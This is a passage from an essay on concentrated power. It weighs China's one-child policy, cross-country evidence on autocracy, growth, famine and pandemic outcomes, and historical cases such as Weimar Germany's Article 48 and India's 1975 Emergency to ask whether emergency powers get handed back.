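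The number of boys born for every 100 girls also rose, from about 107 in 1980 to 110 in 1990, 115 in 2000 and nearly 117 in 2010. If the natural ratio is 106, about one girl in eleven was missing from the births of 2010. Some of those girls were alive but unregistered. Many others were never born, because parents who wanted a son used ultrasound and abortion to get one. A limit on births makes this more likely, since parents have fewer chances to have a son. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because the Cato Institute notes that Armenia and Azerbaijan have very skewed ratios without one.

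### The dispute over births averted

The Chinese government says its one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the claim to a study that the birth-planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The study took the slow decline in China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it in a straight line to 1998. This projection exceeded the actual number of births by 338 million. Officials later raised the figure to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the much larger fall of the 1970s.

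Whyte, Wang and Cai replaced the straight-line projection with the average for 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 but no compulsory limits, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea. The projection gave 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998, whereas the 16 countries averaged 22. China's actual rate was about 16, so the comparison removes about half of the supposed effect. The researchers attribute most of the remaining decline after 1980 to China's much faster economic growth and call the official claim "entirely bogus". Gizmodo reports that some experts put the number of births prevented nearer 100 million.

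Goodkind noticed that the critics had never worked out what their own comparison implied. He projected China's population forward from 1970 using the fertility of other countries, and compared the results with the actual population in 2015:

| Fertility path that China might have followed | Extra people in China by 2015 |
|---|---:|
| Vietnam, which had a milder two-child policy from the late 1980s | 360 million |
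| The critics' 16 countries | 520 million |
| India, where people had less schooling | 940 million |

The numbers are so large because they include the children that girls who were never born would have had. In the 16-country comparison, these children made up most of the births averted each year by 2012.

Goodkind also doubts that prosperity can explain China's low fertility. China reached 1.5 children per woman around 2000, when annual income was only $2,880 per head. Taiwan reached that level in 2001, when its income was more than $27,000 per head. Among the Asian countries he compared, all but Vietnam still had at least 2.1 children per woman when their income passed $3,000. China's fertility fell from 2.2 to about 1.6 in the decade after 1990, just as penalties became harsher, and changed little during the rapid growth that followed. CEPAR's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks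 uproar* reports that the demographer Zhongwei Zhao thinks Goodkind doesn't adequately separate the policy's effects from those of the enormous social changes of the period. Comparing countries by income alone may miss some of those changes, such as the spread of schooling and the move to cities.

Goodkind has good evidence that coercion as a whole had a large effect, but his claim that the one-child policy alone accounts for 400 million people is much weaker. He compares China after 1980 with countries where women were still having 4.6 children each in 1980 and 4 in 1985. Chinese women were having fewer than three, so he is assuming that their fertility would have jumped without the new policy. He gives reasons to expect some rebound, including the break-up of the communes, which weakened officials' control over families. But he also assumes that the government would otherwise have dropped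 birth limits altogether, when the obvious alternative was to keep the existing ones.

In 1979 one official, Liang Zhongtang, proposed a limit of two children per couple, with late marriage and long gaps between births. A 1985 study by John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh found that this could have kept the population below the government's target of 1.2 billion in 2000. Under the one-child policy, China exceeded the target by about 50 million, by Goodkind's figures. The comparison favors Liang's plan, because a projection assumes that couples obey the rules, and real couples often didn't. Even so, it suggests that much of the additional coercion after 1980 did little to help the government meet its stated target.

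Liang's plan would also have involved coercion. The government let Yicheng County in Shanxi try it from the 1980s, and critics of the one-child policy cited the county's low fertility as evidence that a looser rule worked. Later fieldwork found that officials there had enforced the two-child limit harshly, and that births had been below the provincial average since the 1940s.

Fertility fell substantially elsewhere without compulsory limits. The average in the 16 countries dropped from 5.8 children per woman to 1.9 between 1970 and 2015. In India, where the government abandoned compulsion in 1977, it dropped to 2.4. Goodkind himself concludes that very low fertility came to China two or three decades too soon, which implies that it would have come eventually.

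### China after the one-child policy

China relaxed the one-child policy in 2013, then allowed all couples to have two children from January 2016 and three from 2021. Births rose to about 18 million in 2016 but then fell sharply. There were 9.5 million in 2024 and 7.9 million in 2025, the fewest since the founding of the People's Republic. The population has shrunk every year since 2022. The government now pays parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three, and in January 2026 it began charging sales tax on contraceptives, which it had once pressured people to use.

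Both sides can explain why births did not recover. Whyte and colleagues think most Chinese couples already wanted small families for economic reasons, while Goodkind argues that decades of harsh penalties had changed what parents wanted. South Korea never had a one-child rule and has even lower fertility than China, so prosperity and city life can evidently produce the same result. But the limits did make China's present decline in births steeper, because the girls who were not born in the 1990s would now be in their late twenties and early thirties, when many women have children.

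### What officials could have known

In 1970, it was reasonable to take seriously the danger that farmers would not grow enough food. The world's population was growing at about 2% a year, close to the fastest rate ever, and the new varieties of wheat and rice that later raised harvests across Asia had only begun to spread.

By the time the harshest measures began, however, officials had good evidence against them. India's birth rate had started to fall before the Emergency. Its government had also seen the public turn against contraceptive coils in the late 1960s because of their side effects, so it had reason to expect that force would damage trust. China's leaders knew that fertility had halved in ten years, and they already had Liang's proposal. Foreign critics had published objections to *The Limits to Growth*. Song's projections needed independent review, but China had few demographers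 left to do it and no free press in which they could object.

India's experience also tests whether the catastrophe would have happened. Its population has more than doubled since it abandoned compulsory sterilisation, and it has had no famine on anything like the scale that Ehrlich predicted. Defenders of the forecasts can argue that the warnings prevented disaster by encouraging voluntary family planning and better farming. They may be partly right, but that doesn't support coercion. Likewise, the value of averting 400 million births in China would depend on how much worse off a larger China would have been. Gizmodo notes that China beat its target for income per head in 2000 despite missing its population target. A smaller share of children in the population probably helped the economy grow for a time, but China now has fewer workers to support a rapidly ageing population.

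Some forecasts of catastrophe are right, as the chemists' warning about CFCs and the ozone layer was, so the failure of this one is not a reason to dismiss them all. A better-founded forecast would make a stronger case for drastic action, but it would not by itself justify coercion. Suppose Song had been right and any population above 1.2 billion in 2000 would have ruined China. The one-child policy would still have been hard to defend if two children per couple with late marriage could have met the same limit.

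Bostrom's argument is stronger in this respect, because a deadly pathogen that one person could make at home would leave no time for a gradual, voluntary change like the fall in birth rates. India's experience is still relevant to how a government would use its powers against such a danger. Police given a weekly quota of suspected plotters would have the same reason to arrest harmless people as Indian officials had to sterilise the unmarried. If people came to fear government health workers, fewer would accept a vaccine when the pathogen appeared.

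## What comparisons across countries show about autocracy and results

Economists and political scientists have studied how powerful rulers usually perform, using samples of a hundred countries or more. Famous cases such as Stalin's collectivisation, Mao's Great Leap and India's sterilisation campaign can't show what is usual. Most of these studies compare democracies with autocracies. This is only a rough measure of concentrated power, because autocracies range from one-man rule to parties that regularly replace their leaders.

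### Growth after a country democratises

Simple averages are little help in judging whether democracy makes countries richer. Between 1960 and 2010, average income per head was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 elsewhere, but many rich countries had been democracies since long before 1960. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) instead looked at how income changed within a country after it changed its form of government. Their data cover 175 countries and include 122 democratisations. Income usually dips just before a dictatorship falls, so some of the growth afterwards is only recovery. To allow for this, they compared countries that democratised with others that had similar incomes over the previous four years.

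"Democracy Does Cause Growth" estimates that democratising raises a country's income per head by about 0.79% in the first year, and that about 96.3% of any gain carries over to the next. The gains therefore accumulate towards a limit of 0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963), or about 21%. After 25 years, the country would be about 17% richer than if it had not democratised. Two other methods, one of them based on regional waves of democratisation, gave gains of 20% to 25%.

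The calculation assumes that countries that democratised would not have grown faster anyway for reasons that didn't show in their recent income. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. For example, if a new generation of politicians wanted both free trade and free elections, the calculation could attribute growth caused by free trade to democracy.

Other analyses of the same data have found smaller effects. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, let the effect of democracy differ from country to country and found an average gain of about 10%. He also found that the estimate based on regional waves was no longer statistically significant (clearly distinguishable from chance) after he dropped between 3% and 7% of the observations. *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026) finds only weak effects on growth. A modest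 gain from democracy is more likely than a loss, but the 20% estimate now looks too high.

Narita and Sudo (2021), in *The Curse of Democracy*, reached the opposite conclusion for the present century. They compared up to 164 countries and estimated that an increase in democracy equal to the difference between Mexico and Denmark reduced annual growth by 2 percentage points between 2001 and 2019. To test whether democracy caused the slower growth, they used five historical influences on today's governments, such as how many European settlers died of disease in each colony. They admit that none of the five is ideal. For example, a disease that kept settlers away may also have held back the economy directly.

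Acemoglu and colleagues followed countries through a change of regime, whereas Narita and Sudo compared different countries over two decades in which China boomed and high oil prices enriched many autocracies. Narita and Sudo say their result does not depend on China and the United States alone, which is a reason not to dismiss it as a Chinese exception. But they found no such disadvantage for democracies in the 1980s or 1990s, and one unusual period is weak evidence for a general rule.

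### Growth figures that dictators report

All these studies rely largely on governments' own statistics, which an autocrat can falsify with less fear of exposure. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) checked the figures against satellite measurements of light at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Electric light tends to increase with economic activity, and a government can't easily fake it.

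For the same increase in light, reported GDP rose more in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez calculated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In an example from the Becker Friedman Institute, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

The gap between reported GDP and light remained when *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), an earlier version of the study, allowed for economic structure, urbanisation and electrification. These controls address the possibility that an autocracy's economy produces less light per dollar, perhaps because it has more heavy industry and fewer shops. The gap was also wider in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez adds that the exaggeration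 is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, while trade figures are more accurate because trading partners keep their own records. Differences in lighting would not easily explain why some parts of GDP are exaggerated more than others.

Exaggeration on this scale could account for a good part of Narita and Sudo's result. An autocracy that reports 6% growth would really be growing at about 4.4%, and that 1.6-point overstatement is most of the 2-point difference they found. But the 35% is an average, and some autocracies may report honestly.

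### How much difference one ruler makes

An average near zero could mean that rulers hardly matter, or that good and bad ones cancel out. Comparing growth before and after a change of ruler doesn't settle this, because recessions can cause rulers to lose power. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths is unlikely to depend on the economy. For each death, they compared growth in the five years before and after, and checked whether the change was larger than the country's usual ups and downs.

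The deaths of autocrats had a larger effect on growth, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six) raised annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. After ten years, a country would be about 23% richer under such a leader than under an average one, and about 19% poorer under a leader equally far below average. The effects were strongest where the ruler faced no legislature or rival parties. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death, and Mozambique's annual growth rose from −7.7% under Samora Machel to 2.4% after his.

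Growth did not rise or fall on average after the deaths, so the study supports the view that unchecked rulers affect growth, but not that they raise it. Its main weakness is that only about two dozen of the deaths were in democracies, too few to rule out a moderate effect there.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked for the direction of the effect, using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They counted how many autocrats presided over growth significantly above or below the world average. If rulers made no difference, about 2.5% would land in each group by luck:

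| | Expected by luck | Found | Found after allowing for the chance of a change of leader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Autocrats with unusually fast growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Autocrats with unusually slow growth | 2.5% | 6.8% | 15.5% |

Of the 661 autocrats, about 22 did unusually well and 45 unusually badly. Luck alone would produce about 17 of each. The successful autocrats' countries were already growing about as fast in the years before these rulers took power, and Rizio and Skali write that such rulers mostly "ride the wave". Under the unsuccessful autocrats, growth fell after they took over.

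The study gives better evidence that disasters are common than that successes are rare, because its test detects bad rulers more easily than good ones. Growth varies so much from year to year that the test may never detect a leader who really adds one percentage point to annual growth, especially in a short reign. Bad rulers are easier to detect because wars and confiscations can shrink an economy by 10% in a year, while hardly any policy raises growth by that much.

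### South Korea and Singapore

The best cases for autocracy are South Korea and Singapore, two of the countries from which scholars had drawn the wrong conclusions about labour repression. General Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961. By the time his intelligence chief shot him in 1979, income per head had more than tripled. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Income per head there rose from about $500 at independence in 1965 to nearly $12,000 in 1990, not adjusted for inflation. Both men jailed opponents. Lee's government held Chia Thye Poh, a former member of parliament, for 23 years without trial.

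The records of Japan and South Korea show that a poor Asian country could invest heavily and grow fast with elections. Japan was a democracy when its income per head grew by about 8% a year from the mid-1950s to 1973. South Korea democratised in 1987 and kept growing at close to its old pace until the financial crisis of 1997. Both cases count against the argument, made by defenders of Park and Lee, that voters would not have accepted the low consumption that heavy investment requires. The political scientist Samuel Huntington made a similar argument in 1968. The comparisons don't prove that Park and Lee were unnecessary, since their countries might otherwise have had worse leaders.

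Even if Park and Lee deserve most of the credit, anyone who wants to copy their example has to recognise similar leaders before giving them power. Park would have been hard to pick out in 1961. He was an army officer with no record of managing an economy, and his 1962 currency reform failed. Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in the Congo four years after Park's coup, was also an anti-communist officer with American support. Income per head more than halved during his rule, and he accumulated a fortune of around $5 billion.

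Suppose that 5 in every 100 would-be strongmen would greatly improve growth, and that an expert judges each candidate correctly 80% of the time. The expert will approve four of those five, but also 19 of the other 95, so only about one in six approved candidates would greatly improve growth. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted how growth would change after the leader's death, so the obvious facts about a ruler may not help the expert much in choosing.

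The institutions around a ruler may be a better guide to results. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates autocracies in which one person or a small group holds power from those in which a party, a legislature or the army's command structure limits the leader. Singapore under its ruling party is in the second group. Across 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in autocracies with such limits and 1.37% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth a year for fifty years makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise have been.

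Rizio and Skali discuss an economic theory that may explain this. An autocrat has to govern well to keep his job if his supporters can remove him without losing power themselves, but not if he has made them dependent on him. On this account, Singapore did well partly because power there was less concentrated than it looked. Park's rule is harder to explain this way. He faced contested elections in his first decade, but from 1972 he appointed a third of the legislature and could rule by decree, and the economy kept booming.

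The penalty for personal rule is not firmly established. Blattman and colleagues tried six measures of personal rule, which match one another poorly. Even whether Mao counts as a personal dictator depends on the measure used. Only two of the six showed a clear penalty in the main results. But whenever autocracies as a whole did worse than democracies, the autocracies under personal rule accounted for the difference.

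### Sen on famine

Famines show how well governments save lives quickly, which growth figures can't. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. He based this on a comparison of cases, above all India and China. Famine killed between two and three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. Independent India had several serious droughts but no famine on that scale, while China had the famine of the Great Leap Forward.

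Sen thought famines were fairly easy to prevent, because they usually threaten less than a tenth of the population. The government can hire people who have lost their income to do public work so that they can buy food, as the Indian state of Maharashtra did for millions in the drought of 1973. A free press tells the government where people are hungry, and the prospect of an election gives it a reason to act.

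The known exceptions mostly involve weak or partial democracies. Bangladesh had an elected government in 1974, when a famine killed perhaps a million people or more. Sudan also had an elected government in 1988, when about 250,000 people died in the south, but civil war had prevented much of the region from voting. Critics also cite smaller famines in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that none of these countries was a functioning democracy, but if their only evidence is the famines themselves, the claim becomes true by definition. A safer claim is that elections and a free press make large famines much less likely where they reach the people at risk.

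Democracies do less about hunger that never becomes news than about famine. In 1989 Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that, in normal times, India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate. Every eight years, these extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's great famine. Much of the difference came from basic health care and food distribution, which China's government had spread widely. This is one of the strongest points in favour of a capable autocracy, although Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala achieved low death rates with elected governments.

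In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, Stasavage finds both the strengths and the weaknesses of central power in much older famines. In response to a drought in 1012, the Chinese emperor Zhenzong sent the stricken areas thirty thousand bushels of a fast-ripening, drought-resistant rice, along with officials to teach farmers how to grow it. In 862, an earlier emperor had kept taking food from starving provinces to feed his armies. Central power made both responses possible, and the peasants had no say in either. Edward II of England could not have hidden the famine of 1315 from his parliament, but he had only a few dozen officials and could do little about it.

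### Natural disasters

Sen compared whole systems of government, while Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested emergency powers directly in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022). They scored constitutions by how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains. In natural disasters of similar severity, more people tended to die in countries whose constitutions granted more generous emergency powers.

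They had expected the reverse. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power, and so pay less attention to relief. Myanmar's generals did something like this in 2008. A cyclone left about 138,000 people dead or missing, and the government delayed foreign relief workers while it went ahead with a referendum on a constitution that protected the army's power.

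The study's main weakness is that countries don't adopt constitutions at random. A country with poor roads and a weak civil service may have given its president wide powers because little else worked, and it would lose many people in an earthquake under any constitution. What officials do can also differ from what the constitution allows. And some autocracies handle disasters well. Oxfam America counted only 16 deaths in Cuba from six hurricanes between 1996 and 2002, thanks to drills, early warnings and mass evacuations. The study is stronger evidence that extra powers don't reliably save lives than that they cause deaths.

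### Covid-19

The pandemic tested nearly every government at the same time. Researchers at the Varieties of Democracy project in Sweden recorded how more than 140 governments used their emergency powers. The violations they looked for included discrimination, abusive enforcement, measures with no time limit, curbs on the legislature or the press, and official disinformation. Strictness did not count as a violation, so a harsh lockdown with a legal basis and an end date was acceptable.

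*Worth the Sacrifice?* (2020), by Seraphine Maerz and colleagues, and *Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, found no sign that governments that committed more violations of democratic standards had fewer Covid-19 deaths. This is unsurprising for some violations, such as silencing journalists, which do nothing directly to slow infections. Both studies' main weakness is that they used officially reported deaths. Governments that censor the press are also more likely to hide deaths, which should have made violations look more effective than they were. On the other hand, governments facing the worst outbreaks may have been more tempted to commit violations, which would have hidden any benefit.

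Narita and Sudo found that autocracies fared much better than democracies against Covid-19 in 2020. They estimated that an increase in democracy as large as the gap between Mexico and Denmark was associated with 350 more reported deaths per million people, although they warned that misreporting could have affected the result. Their data end before vaccines arrived and before China gave up trying to eliminate the virus.

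China's record changed greatly over those three years. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease, and officials suppressed news of the outbreak for weeks. On 23 January 2020 the government locked down the city, and within about two months it had almost stopped the virus nationwide. Few governments could have acted so forcefully. For most of the next two years, life in China was more normal than in Europe or America, and far fewer people died there.

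The policy became harder to defend as the virus grew more contagious. In the spring of 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. China's economy grew by only 3% that year, against a target of about 5.5%. The government had not approved the most effective foreign vaccines for general use, and only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster by late November. After protests in several cities, the government dropped most restrictions on 7 December, at the start of winter.

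Officials at first reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the following five weeks. A study in *JAMA Network Open* (2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in the first two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. The estimate relied on obituaries at Beijing universities and internet searches for funeral homes, because the government did not publish the necessary figures.

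The central estimate is about 1,300 deaths per million people. The United States had reported more than 3,000 per million by the end of 2022, so China did better than the richest large democracy. China did worse than New Zealand, which also kept the virus out at first, but vaccinated nearly all its old people before reopening and had almost no excess deaths by the end of 2022. New Zealand had the advantage of being a remote island, but China had the same two years to vaccinate people, and its government had more power to organise the vaccinations.

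Estimates of excess deaths have also changed the comparison between other countries. The World Health Organization put the global total for 2020 and 2021 at about 14.9 million, nearly three times the number of reported Covid-19 deaths. Russia's total was more than three times the official count. But the largest gap in absolute numbers was in India, a democracy, where the organisation estimated 4.7 million excess deaths, about ten times the official figure. India's government disputed the estimate.

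Vageesh Jain and colleagues (2022) found lower excess mortality in the more democratic of 78 countries. But countries that publish good death records tend to be richer and freer, and China was not in the sample. A separate analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (2022) found lower infection rates where people had more trust in their government and in one another, though a ruler can't order people to trust him as he can order them to stay at home.

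### The value of being able to remove a ruler

On average, concentrated power appears to do slightly worse than shared power for growth and no better in emergencies. But results vary widely, and this matters more to anyone deciding whether to hand over power, because it makes the ability to remove a bad ruler valuable. Suppose a ruler is equally likely to be good or bad. A country that must keep its first ruler for twenty years can expect to be well governed half the time. If it can replace a bad ruler every four years, with the same odds each time, it can expect to be well governed about 81% of the time. This assumes that people can tell good rulers from bad, which false statistics make harder.

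Most errors in the data favour autocracies, which overstate growth and can hide deaths, so better figures would probably make them look worse. But elections don't guarantee honest records, as India's uncounted deaths show.

A study of coups by the economist Erik Meyersson is the best available model for a stronger test. Meyersson compared successful coups with failed ones, so every country in the sample had been unstable enough for someone to attempt one. Successful coups against elected governments reduced growth by about one percentage point a year over the following decade. Successful plotters may still differ from failed ones, since better organised officers are more likely to win, but the two groups of countries are much more alike than dictatorships and democracies in general.

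Researchers could extend this design to close votes on emergency powers, and measure the results with night lights and independent death surveys instead of official figures. They would need to score each authority's scope, oversight, duration and how it can be ended, instead of using a single label such as "autocracy". They could also ask experts to predict how each new ruler would perform, and publish the predictions in advance. If the experts did no better than chance over twenty years, the success of Park and Lee would be no reason to trust the next candidate.

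## Whether emergency powers are given back

An authority strong enough to end a crisis may also be strong enough to keep its power afterwards. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The person taking power promises to give it back, and may mean it, but nobody can hold him to the promise once he commands the army, the police and the treasury. Hobbes thought promises were mere words without force to back them.

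A rough calculation shows why a ruler might not give back emergency powers. Suppose he values staying in power permanently at 100, a safe retirement at 20 and being overthrown at −100. He should then try to stay only if his chance of succeeding is above 60%. Emergency powers raise that chance, because they let him arrest rivals and close newspapers. If he abuses them, he also has more reason to fear punishment after he leaves. If he expects to go to prison, and values that at −50, he will try to stay with any chance above 25%. The rulers who have abused their powers most are therefore the least likely to return them. People who foresee this may refuse to grant emergency powers even when they need them.

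### Britain and America after 1945

In May 1940 the British Parliament took one day to give ministers power over every person and all property in the country. The government rationed food and detained about 1,800 people without trial, many of them suspected fascists. It gave up the power to detain people without trial in May 1945 but kept most of the economic controls. The Labour government that took office in July wanted them for rebuilding, and in 1946 it began to ration bread, which had not been rationed during the war. Meat rationing lasted until 1954, and the army was still calling up conscripts in 1960.

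Britain also kept its wartime identity cards until 1952. Clarence Willcock was convicted after refusing to show his card to a policeman in December 1950. Appeal judges upheld the conviction but criticised the police for routinely using a wartime security measure for other purposes. A new government scrapped the cards within a year of the judgment.

The United States moved faster. Federal spending fell from about 43% of GDP in 1944 to 11% in 1948, close to its level before the war. The government closed its censorship office within months of the victory over Japan. Meat was scarce in the run-up to the November 1946 election, in which voters gave the Republicans control of Congress, and days later the government ended most of the remaining price controls. But the number of Americans paying income tax, which rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million in 1945, never returned to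 its prewar level. Employers still deduct the tax from wages, as they have since 1943.

Elections were a major reason governments gave up emergency powers in both countries. Rationing inconvenienced nearly every household, and Britain's Conservatives won the 1951 election after promising to end it. Withholding tax from wages survived, perhaps partly because people tolerate a tax more easily when they never receive the money.

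### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. Officials and businesses that depend on a programme lobby to keep it, court rulings that approved new powers remain as precedents, and people get used to the government's larger role. Higgs focused more on the scope of government authority than on spending, because a legal power can remain in force for years without being used or costing anything.

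The history of one American law supports him. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. Although the United States was at peace in March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt relied on the act to close every bank in the country, and Congress approved his action afterwards. In 1977 Congress moved the law's peacetime powers into a new statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which President Donald Trump used in 2025 to impose tariffs on most of the world.

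Spending figures give Higgs's argument less support. American federal spending was almost back to its pre-war share of GDP by 1948, and much of its later growth came from pensions and health care, which Congress expanded in peacetime. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet by 1980 its government was spending around 60% of GDP. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American federal spending rose from 21% of GDP in 2019 to 31% in 2020, then fell to about 23% by 2023. Some of the remaining increase would have happened anyway, because the population was ageing and interest rates had risen. Crises clearly leave new taxes and legal powers behind, but they explain at most part of the size of modern governments.

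### Germany from 1930 to 1933

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take whatever measures he considered necessary to restore public order. He could suspend seven basic rights, including free speech and protection from arrest. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could cancel any of these measures by a simple majority. However, another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag, which left him free to rule by decree until voters elected a new one.

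Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first president, used Article 48 more than 130 times, mostly during the revolts and hyperinflation of the early 1920s. Normal government then resumed, and the article was hardly used between 1925 and 1930.

In March 1930 the governing coalition broke up over how to pay for unemployment benefits. Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg, appointed Heinrich Brüning as chancellor, although Brüning had no majority in the Reichstag. When the Reichstag rejected part of Brüning's budget in July, he enacted it by decree. The Reichstag voted 236 to 222 to cancel the decree, so Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

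After that, the Social Democrats stopped voting to cancel decrees because they feared another election would help the Nazis again. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 but only 5 in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from 5 to 66. In July 1932 the next chancellor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 to depose the government of Prussia, the state where three-fifths of Germans lived, and took control of its police.

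Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 28 February, the day after the Reichstag building burned, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending all seven rights that the constitution let him suspend in an emergency, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. On 23 March, with the Communist deputies in jail or in hiding and stormtroopers in the chamber, the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws, including laws that broke the constitution. This Enabling Act was due to expire after four years, but the Nazis renewed it three times. The February decree stayed in force until 1945.

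In the two years before July 1932, Article 48 made it easier to govern without a majority, at a time when the parties other than the Nazis and Communists might still have put one together. It also accustomed Germans to laws that no parliament had passed. Defenders of emergency powers can point out that the Nazis and Communists together won more than half the seats in July 1932, so by then no democratic majority was possible with or without the article. The same article did far less harm under Ebert, who wanted the republic to survive, than under Hindenburg, whose advisers wanted to replace it with something more authoritarian.

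### India's Emergency

On 12 June 1975 a court in Allahabad found Indira Gandhi guilty of misusing government officials in her 1971 election campaign. It cancelled her seat in Parliament and barred her from elected office for six years. A Supreme Court judge let her remain prime minister while she appealed, but not vote in Parliament. The opposition called for mass protests to make her resign. Late on 25 June, at her request, the president declared an emergency on the grounds that "internal disturbance" threatened India's security. Her cabinet learned of it the next morning. India was already under an emergency, because nobody had ended the one from its 1971 war with Pakistan.

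The legal restraints failed one after another. Gandhi's Congress party had a two-thirds majority in Parliament, and several opposition members were in jail. Parliament approved the proclamation, barred the courts from reviewing it, and rewrote election law retroactively to clear her. The government detained about 110,000 people, and in April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that they could not challenge their imprisonment. Parliament postponed the election due in March 1976 and later extended its own term from five years to six.

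In January 1977 Gandhi called an election she could have put off for another year. Historians disagree about why. Inflation had fallen, harvests were good and her intelligence service reportedly told her she would win. Criticism from abroad seems to have hurt her, and she may have wanted voters to endorse her son Sanjay as her eventual successor. She probably underestimated how angry people were about forced sterilisation, because her censors had kept newspapers from reporting it. Congress lost the election, and Gandhi lost her seat. Her government revoked the emergency on 21 March, and she resigned the next day.

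The new parliament amended the constitution in 1978 to make another such emergency harder to declare. The government can no longer cite "internal disturbance" and must show that there is war, foreign attack or armed rebellion. The cabinet must request the proclamation in writing. Both houses have to approve it within a month, and again every six months, by two-thirds of those voting. A simple majority of the lower house can end it at any time. The government cannot suspend the right to life and liberty even during an emergency.

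India has not had a national emergency since, but leaders can concentrate power in other ways. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government used state-level emergency measures and then a constitutional change to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018 and 2019. It calls the many presidential orders of that period "undeclared rule by executive decree".

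### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

Germany and India are famous partly because their emergencies went so badly. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney looked for a general pattern in 60 democracies from 1974 onwards. They argue that an emergency is an ideal tool for a leader who wants to weaken democracy while appearing to respect the constitution. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), used data up to 2016 and found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 5 in 100 democracies would normally start to decline in a given year, about 8 in 100 would do so under an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without any decline.

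The association could also arise because democracies already in trouble declare more emergencies. Lührmann and Rooney accept this possibility and compare emergencies to a fever, a symptom that may also make the patient worse. A shock such as a terrorist attack could also cause both the emergency and the decline. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics, rather than through emergency powers. Germany's emergency decrees between 1930 and 1933 fit the comparison well, since the republic was already failing when they began and grew weaker each year they continued.

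Official start and end dates can also mislead. France's emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted almost two years, as the New Statesman noted, and let officials order house arrests and police raids without a judge's approval. Before it ended, parliament wrote milder versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. A study that relies on dates would count the emergency powers as fully given back.

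Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, offered a psychological explanation for government overreach in a 2021 BBC article. He described a "stomp reflex", in which leaders respond to a threat with force and control. They expect the public to panic or riot, although sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that people help one another. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans took police off search and rescue to stop looting, while exaggerated stories of violence were spreading. If Kemp is right, governments often take emergency powers to deal with a danger that doesn't exist.

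But the reflex is far from universal. In early 2020 the presidents of the United States and Brazil played down Covid-19. Kemp's argument also fits the first days of a crisis better than the years afterwards. Any panic Gandhi felt had time to pass, and jailing her opponents was useful to her whether or not she had panicked.

### America's permanent emergencies

Emergencies declared by American presidents often remain in force after those presidents leave office. In 1973 a Senate committee found four still in force, including one that Roosevelt had declared during the banking crisis of 1933. The committee concluded, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, that most Americans had "lived all of their lives under emergency rule".

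Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Bunk's *The Making of Emergencies* describes its three safeguards. Congress could end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto, every emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, and Congress would meet every six months to consider ending it. None of them has worked as intended. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overrule the executive with votes that the president has no chance to veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) points out that Congress now needs two-thirds majorities to end an emergency against the president's wishes. The president can renew an emergency with just a brief notice, and Congress has not held the six-monthly meetings.

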